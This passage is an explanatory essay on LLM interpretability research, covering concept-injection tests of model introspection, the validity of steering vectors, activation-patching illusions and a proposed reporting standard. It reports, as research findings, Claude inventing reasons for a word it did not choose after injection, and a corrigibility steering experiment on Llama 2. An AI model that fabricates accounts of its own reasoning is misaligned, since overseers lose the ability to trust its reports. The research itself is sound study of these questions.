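*Introspection or entropy?* proposes an explanation that doesn't involve introspection. Its author repeated the experiment on 14 open-weight models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. In this explanation, injection first makes the model less certain of its answers, which reduces its preference for "no". Once the model has said that it detects a thought, it has to say what the thought is about, and the active steering vector supplies the word. The author calls this second step concept leakage.

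If $m$ is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, the first step amounts to

$$m_{\text{injected}} \approx (1 - c)\,m,$$

where $c$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the disturbance. This differs from a yes-bias, because it pushes a confident "yes" towards "no" as well.

It also shows how a control like Lindsey's could miss the effect. Suppose injection halves the gap, and the model starts out much surer that the Earth isn't flat than that nobody has injected a thought:

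| Question | Gap before | Gap after | YES before | YES after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −5 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | −2 | 1.8% | 12% |

The gap moves further on the factual question, but counting answers would show "yes" becoming common only on the question about injected thoughts. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem, which is why *Introspection or entropy?* compares shifts in logits. Across the 14 models, the shift on the question about injected thoughts exceeded the shift on factual questions by an average of only 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163.

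That average is near zero, but the models differed widely. The detection question shifted 4.14 more than the other kind of question in Qwen 1.7B and 3.27 more in Llama 3B, but 2.83 less in Qwen 32B and 2.79 less in OLMo 7B. The author attributes this to the questions' different starting gaps, and the starting gap did predict the shift well across questions.

The author reversed the questions to separate loss of certainty from a yes-bias, asking whether the Earth is round and whether this was a control trial. Several models became less likely to say the Earth is round, as the account predicts. Other models did not fit the account. Injection made Qwen 14B *more* likely to say it was in a control trial and shifted Gemma 1B towards YES on both kinds of question. The author suggests the wording about control trials may have confused some models.

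The author's mismatch test provides stronger evidence against the claim that models know what was injected. For example, the author injects either oceans or an unrelated concept, such as masquerades, and then asks the model a yes-or-no question about a thought of oceans. A model that can recognise the injected concept should say yes more often when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding about content, although they and the author draw different conclusions about introspection.

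Some other results are harder to explain with the entropy account. Reducing the gap towards zero can never make YES more likely than NO, so it can't by itself explain why more than half of Qwen3-235B's coherent answers at layer 30 claimed a detection. The account also predicts that steering should make "yes" relatively more likely on plain factual questions, but Lederman and Mahowald mostly found the opposite in the two largest models. And it doesn't obviously explain how Llama 3.1 8B could find the injected sentence among ten. Loss of certainty probably explains much of the apparent detection in small models, but not everything that happens in large ones.

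### An anomaly or an injected thought?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's claims of detection would not establish introspection even if they survived all these controls. They set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which requires the model's report to depend on something that nobody could work out from the input alone. Concept injection meets this condition by design, because the prompt is the same with or without the vector. The second is second-order computation, which requires the model to represent something *about* its own representations, and not just use them.

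They illustrate the difference with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passes a threshold. The program would detect injections reliably without monitoring its states in any interesting sense. Using hidden states isn't enough to count as introspection, because every computation in a language model uses them, including judging whether a film review is positive.

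In Lindsey's experiment, a model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has injected a vector, so a model that can detect only unusual states would do just as well as one that can detect injections. To separate these abilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept instead of a vector doing so. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions told them to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

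The gaslight result is good evidence that these models don't recognise injections as such. They could still be detecting their own unusual states, since a model could correctly register that something is odd and be wrong about the cause. Lindsey had already suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald regard it as a form of introspection, and compare it with an influential 1977 theory that people notice something about their own minds and then make up an explanation. Singh and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for something stronger, so part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the data.

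Other definitions give different answers. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, requires a process that gives the model information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. Whether concept injection meets this definition depends on what the third party can see. A model that detects an injection has an advantage over someone who sees only the prompt, since the prompt doesn't show whether there was one. But someone who can read the activations might do better than the model by checking the length of the activation vectors.

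### What the open models can't settle about Claude

Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain as a reaction to just any disturbance to the activations. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally said it was an accident. After Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations for the earlier sentence, Claude more often accepted "bread" as its own answer and invented a reason for it. Injecting a random other concept did not have the same effect, so the content of the vector mattered. Claude could still repeat the original sentence when asked, which suggests that it had not simply misread the sentence.

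This does not prove that Claude inspects a record of its intentions, because an earlier trace of bread might just make the word seem more plausible in context. But it is a better test of content than asking the model to name a concept while the steering is still on. Neither of the attempts on Llama 3.1 405B repeated this test.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research, reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that do not involve introspection. Shiller also examined how models' trained denials of having mental states affect their answers. Shiller found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Shiller considers the question open because outsiders cannot test the most plausible candidates for introspection,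 the leading companies' models. But Shiller argues that if similar behaviour in open models has other explanations, it is up to researchers with access to the closed models to show that those models are different.

It seems fair to put the burden of proof there for the claim about introspection. Whether or not models introspect, large open models do claim injected thoughts more often when a concept has been injected, at least at certain layers. Lederman and Mahowald's data show this over hundreds of concepts. Anthropic could give Claude the tests that have caused the most trouble for open models, including the hands and cow questions, the mismatch test and the gaslight prompts. Lindsey's published controls include none of these. If Claude distinguished injections from misleading prompts, and said yes to oceans but not to masquerades, the explanations that work for the open models would no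 longer be enough.

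## What a steering effect must show to count as real

A researcher who calls a steering effect real could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Steering changed the output | The same prompts with and without steering, in large enough numbers to rule out chance |
| The change is specific to the concept | Matched random directions and features, and a related concept that should not change |
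| The effect holds elsewhere | New prompts, other kinds of task and, for a general claim, other models |
| The model itself uses this direction for this concept | Tests at strengths that occur on ordinary text, including removal of the direction |

None of these claims implies the next. For example, steering strongly in almost any direction will change the output, so a change in output isn't necessarily specific to the concept.

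A specific effect may also be confined to one kind of task. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. They used the same vectors at the same strengths in both settings, and tried nine ways of making the vectors. The models' self-reports and behavior depended on largely separate directions. A vector could therefore make a model describe itself as more risk-seeking without making it take more risks, and questionnaires alone would not reveal the difference.

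Finally, an effect that appears on every prompt may still rely on a direction that the model doesn't normally use for the concept. This is the hardest possibility to rule out, because steering only shows what happens when an experimenter changes the activations.

### From steering to representation

The usual argument that a feature represents a concept has three premises:

1. The feature is active when the text is about the Eiffel Tower.
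2. Strengthening the feature makes the model write about the Eiffel Tower.
3. Any part of a model that meets both conditions represents the concept.
4. So the feature represents the Eiffel Tower.

Experiments can test the first two premises, but the third depends on what "represents" means. For their coffee feature, Ronge and colleagues used the two-part definition from Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). In full, a model part $U$ represents a learned concept $C$ if:

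- **Coactivation:** $U$ is active when the model receives instances of $C$.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating $U$ takes away or changes the functional role of $C$ in the model's prediction.

For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from solving common addition problems it could solve before. Freiesleben uses "represents" in the same sense as when we say $m$ represents mass in Newton's laws, so the definition doesn't require the network to have a mind.

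According to Freiesleben, having a concept includes being able to do things with it, as a child who has learned addition can solve problems she has never seen. The functional role of the Eiffel Tower concept might include identifying which city the tower is in and recognising the tower from a description. Making a model mention the tower more often tests little of this.

Most demonstrations strengthen a feature, which shows that its direction can produce the concept. The addition example instead removes a feature, which tests whether the model's output depends on that feature. If removal has no effect, that is only weak evidence against the feature, because the model may have several features for the same concept, such as a landmark.

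Some definitions are stricter. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) uses five conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. One is that concepts combine into thoughts that inherit their content from their parts. Steering with one feature at a time can't test that condition.

### A vector for the word "Eiffel"

A steering vector might do nothing except raise the logit of the word "Eiffel" by 10 at every position. If the word is a single token with an unsteered probability of one in a million, steering multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2.2%. A 200-token answer then has about a 99% chance of containing the word.

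Once the model has written "Eiffel", the word becomes part of its input, and the model will probably continue with "Tower" and then something about Paris. Its answers would be about the tower even though the vector contains nothing about iron, height or France.

This vector would pass many of the usual tests. A judge would find the concept in the answers, random directions would not have the same effect, and the vector would work on new prompts. Researchers could build a similar one for any open-weight model from its output matrix. On a loose reading, it also meets Freiesleben's conditions. Its direction is strongly present when the model is about to write "Eiffel", which mostly happens in texts about the tower, and changing its strength affects how often the tower comes up.

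A researcher can distinguish a vector for the Eiffel Tower from one that only promotes the word "Eiffel" by setting the word's probability to zero. The word vector then has no effect, but the tower vector should still make the model write about an iron landmark in Paris. Another test is to steer on a prompt such as "The landmark I am thinking of is in the city of". The tower vector should make "Paris" more likely, and the word vector should not. The researcher can also check activations on text about the programming language Eiffel, since a feature for the tower should not be active on a discussion of the language's syntax.

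Louapre's steered Llama described itself as a large metal structure. The word vector would be unlikely to cause this unless "Eiffel" had appeared earlier in the answer, so the real feature probably does more than promote a name. The ban would be a better test of this.

### The right output by the wrong route

Even a stricter reading of the two conditions can fail. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that copying part of the activations can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway.

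The toy network has three internal numbers. For an input $x$, they are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The output therefore comes from the third number alone. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero during normal operation, though changing it would change the output.

Now take the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third number entirely. If the input changes by $\delta$ and the researcher copies only the part of the change that lies along $\mathbf{v}$, the internal numbers change by

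$$\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2},\ \tfrac{\delta}{2},\ 0\right), \qquad\text{and the output changes by}\qquad 2 \times \tfrac{\delta}{2} = \delta.$$

That is exactly the change that the new input would have caused. The direction also passes the activation test, because the network's internal state along $\mathbf{v}$ is proportional to $x$. It even passes a removal test, because removing the part along $\mathbf{v}$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$ and the output falls to zero. Yet the network never computes its answer this way on real inputs.

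The second number is a clue because it is no longer zero, the only value it takes on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction and patching along a difference of averages, move activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the behaviour the researcher hoped to see.

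Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what is being claimed. Which pathway produces the text doesn't matter to someone who only wants a chatbot that talks about a bridge, but it does matter for a claim about how the model normally works. Steering may be especially prone to this problem because the strengths that work are often higher than any activation the feature reaches on ordinary text.

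In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and others objected to calling these effects illusions and argued that the effects can reveal latent causal structure in the network. That is fair, since the toy network does have a connection from its second number to its output. But the existence of that connection doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Hewitt's two experiments

A vector that steers towards a concept still needs these checks. Under the linear representation hypothesis, every concept is a direction, so the vector has presumably found the right one. Chris Olah of Anthropic set out two parts of the hypothesis in July 2024. "Intensity as scaling" means that moving further along a direction makes the feature stronger, and "composition as addition" means that adding two directions gives both features at once. In November 2026, Hewitt reported a counterexample to each, using vectors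 trained by gradient descent on ordinary language models.

The intensity experiment uses one direction, $\mathbf{v}$, at four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_i\mathbf{v}$ steers the model for task $i$ but not for the other three. One task is to write a response that an LLM judge will rate as negative in sentiment. If scaling $\mathbf{v}$ controlled the intensity of a behaviour, adding more of $\mathbf{v}$ should produce more of the same behaviour, but here it produces a different one.

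The composition experiment adds two vectors that each steer for a different task. The sum should steer for both tasks, but it steers for a third, unrelated one.

Geometry helps explain these results. Increasing the strength moves the activations along a straight line, but the later layers are not linear, so different points on the line can have quite different effects. A steering vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, and training can apparently find a line that passes through four useful regions.

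These experiments show that a direction can steer a model without having the same meaning at every strength. They also show that successful steering doesn't prove a direction is the model's representation of a task, since $\mathbf{v}$ steers for four tasks and can't be *the* direction for each of them.

The experiments don't show that most directions behave this way. Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to the habit of relying on linearity. The experiments also don't show that a model reading ordinary text represents unrelated concepts at different points along one line, because the trained vectors may move activations to places that no text would.

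### Learned vectors and found vectors

A defender of the hypothesis could therefore object that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, while SAE features and subtraction vectors come from activations the model produced. Hewitt anticipates this and sees no reason to call vectors derived from activations more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and trained vectors steer better while doing less damage to the text. Hewitt invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. No one seems to have published a reply yet.

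However, the fact that a direction steers better is not good evidence that it is natural to the model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared copying one trained direction from another run with copying the model's whole state at the same place. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a trained direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as copying the whole state, even though the whole state includes that direction.

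The effects of perpendicular parts provably add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find parts whose effect exceeds that of the whole. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

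In the same model, at the word "cherished" in layer 10, the trained direction had 8.5 times the effect of the whole state. Holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 89% of the direction's effect, so the direction worked mostly by changing how strongly the model attended to different words. A trained vector may therefore steer better because it makes the network do something it doesn't ordinarily do.

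Tanyel and Ayvaz also come close to the formal distinction that Hewitt asks for. Under certain conditions, a direction made by subtracting averages has the same first-order effect as copying the whole state from another run, while a direction trained for a larger effect exceeds that of copying. The conditions are restrictive, because all the pairs of inputs must change the activations along a single line. The result is also limited to patching, where that other run determines how far the activations move. In steering, the researcher chooses the distance, and a direction taken from real activations can still have an unnatural effect at ten times its natural strength.

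A direction could also be called natural if it matches the change between the two members of many counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ in one concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) uses such pairs to formalise the hypothesis. Someone would have to check that no vector like Hewitt's meets this definition. Neurons are natural in a simpler sense, because their directions are part of the model's weights. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, but that doesn't show that the meaning holds at every strength.

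Researchers could test how far the problem extends to found vectors without settling the definition. They could steer an open-weight model with a few hundred SAE features and subtraction vectors, each at many strengths, and score each answer for the target concept and a range of unrelated ones. If the dominant concept rarely changed before the text became incoherent, Hewitt's vectors would look like special cases.

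### Should steering explain the model or only control it?

Anthropic has used steering to check its interpretations of features. The best argument for this is that a feature's label implies a prediction about what strengthening the feature will do, and that prediction can be wrong. A correct interpretation would be valuable because researchers could use it to predict what a model will do in untested situations, including ones too rare or dangerous to test.

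The strength of the evidence from a successful check depends on which explanations are being compared. Suppose strengthening a feature has an 80% chance of producing text about coffee if the label "coffee" is right, and a 5% chance if the feature is about something unrelated. Success then multiplies the odds of the label over the unrelated alternative by 16. But if the alternative is a feature for the letters "coff", which might also produce text about coffee 80% of the time, the result doesn't favour either explanation. The researcher needs a prompt on which the two predictions differ, such as one about a funeral, where the "coff" feature might produce "coffin" instead.

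Ronge and colleagues would judge steering by how well it lets researchers predict and control the output. They compare this standard with approving a drug. Regulators require evidence of benefits and side effects in varied groups of patients, along with instructions for safe use, but not a complete account of how the drug affects every molecular pathway. On this view, a feature with a misleading label could still be a good way to control the output if researchers have measured its effects.

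This standard lets people agree on whether a feature passes without agreeing on what representation is. Hewitt reaches a similar conclusion from the failures of linearity, and recommends strong evaluations and whatever works best for controlling and monitoring models. The standard's weakness is that a trial supports conclusions only about cases like those tested. Someone trying to misuse a model will look for prompts unlike the ones in the evaluation, and the tests alone give little reason to expect the same effect on those prompts.

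For most reproductions, prediction and control are the better standard, because they cover the first three claims and nearly everything a user of steering needs to know. They can't establish whether the model uses the direction in its ordinary processing. A study that claims it does must first meet this standard and then provide evidence about that processing.

### Published proposals for evaluation

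*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an evaluation should use open-ended text, take account of the probabilities behind the sampled words, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include an informative baseline.

In two examples from Llama 2 7B Chat, a steering vector worked on a multiple-choice question but not in ordinary conversation. The model was steered with a subtraction vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, and asked whether it authorised a change to its programming. When the prompt listed two options, the model chose "Yes". Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

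In the other example, they steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. In the single sampled answer, it chose to wait, so steering seemed to have failed, but the vector had made the other choice much more likely. At the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

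Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations of each prompt, one that showed the target behaviour and one that showed the opposite. They measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each kind, focusing on cases where the unsteered model least preferred the target behaviour. In the hardest quarter of cases, Inference-Time Intervention, a method that edits selected attention heads, raised the score of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered the score of false ones by 0.08. The vector for short-term thinking lowered both scores, by 0.02 for matching continuations and 0.05 for opposite ones, which a single score for the gap between them would have hidden.

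This method only partly meets the requirement for open-ended text, because Llama scored sentences that GPT-4 had written. A vector that makes such a sentence more likely won't necessarily make Llama write anything like it. The method works best alongside a judge's scores for Llama's own answers.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* adds that researchers should report damage to the model, for example with small versions of standard benchmarks and perplexity on high-quality text. To check a claim that the network uses a location, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose measuring the effect of copying the whole state there and reporting the trained direction's effect as a multiple of it. If copying the whole state does nothing, they advise against concluding that the network uses that location. This check can show that a direction's effect is larger than the whole state's, but it can't confirm that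 the direction is the right one, because the misleading direction in the toy network had exactly the same effect as the whole state.

### A short reporting standard

These proposals and the failures described above suggest that a report of a steering effect should include:

1. Which of the four claims it makes.
2. The exact model, layer, direction, operation and tokens, with the strength relative to the activation norm and to the feature's natural maximum.
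3. Success rates on a fixed set of prompts with and without steering, with separate scores for the concept, relevance, fluency and accuracy.
4. The same scores for matched random directions and for the most plausible rival concept, word or answer letter.
5. Results in free text on prompts that played no part in choosing the settings, including the share that moved the wrong way.
6. Results at every strength tried, including the failures.
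7. For a claim that the model uses the direction, the effect of removing it, a comparison with copying the whole state, a check that activations stay in their natural range, and a test that doesn't depend on the concept's name.

The table compares four well-known results with the four claims. For concept injection, the "concept" is the presence of an injected thought, and the last column covers whether the model reports on its own state.

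| Result | Output changed | Specific to the concept | Holds elsewhere | Model's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Yes, in transcripts, but with no success rate | Probably, since damage wouldn't produce a bridge | Many prompts in the public demo, but no scores | Not shown; the paper's clamp was 10 times the natural maximum |
| Eiffel Tower Llama | Yes, in a scored test | Probably, for the same reason | On 400 prompts, but at least 56% of answers failed a criterion with basic steering | Not shown; the best strength was 1.8 times the natural maximum |
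| Coffee feature in layer 18 | Yes, in a few transcripts | Partly; positive and negative steering had opposite effects | Little evidence, from a few prompts with one seed | Suggestive; examples fit both of Freiesleben's conditions |
| Concept injection | Yes, over hundreds of concepts in large open models | Disputed; Qwen also accepted other odd claims | In several models, but it varies by layer and prompt | Not shown; detecting a disturbance could be enough |

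The coffee feature has some of the best evidence of use but some of the weakest evidence of reliability, so studies don't always establish the four claims in order. Its most informative example is the prompt about a Swedish breakfast, which described coffee without naming it. Steering away from coffee made the model describe something else, which is what we'd expect if the feature helps the model identify the drink. But steering might have only suppressed the word "coffee". Asking where the drink's beans grow would help to distinguish the two explanations.

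The Eiffel Tower feature would be the easiest to test further, because its model and SAE are public. A researcher could set the feature to zero while Llama answers questions about the tower, and compare its errors with those it makes on questions about other landmarks. If Llama still answered the tower questions correctly, the researcher could also zero the other Eiffel Tower features that Louapre found, in case they carry the same information.
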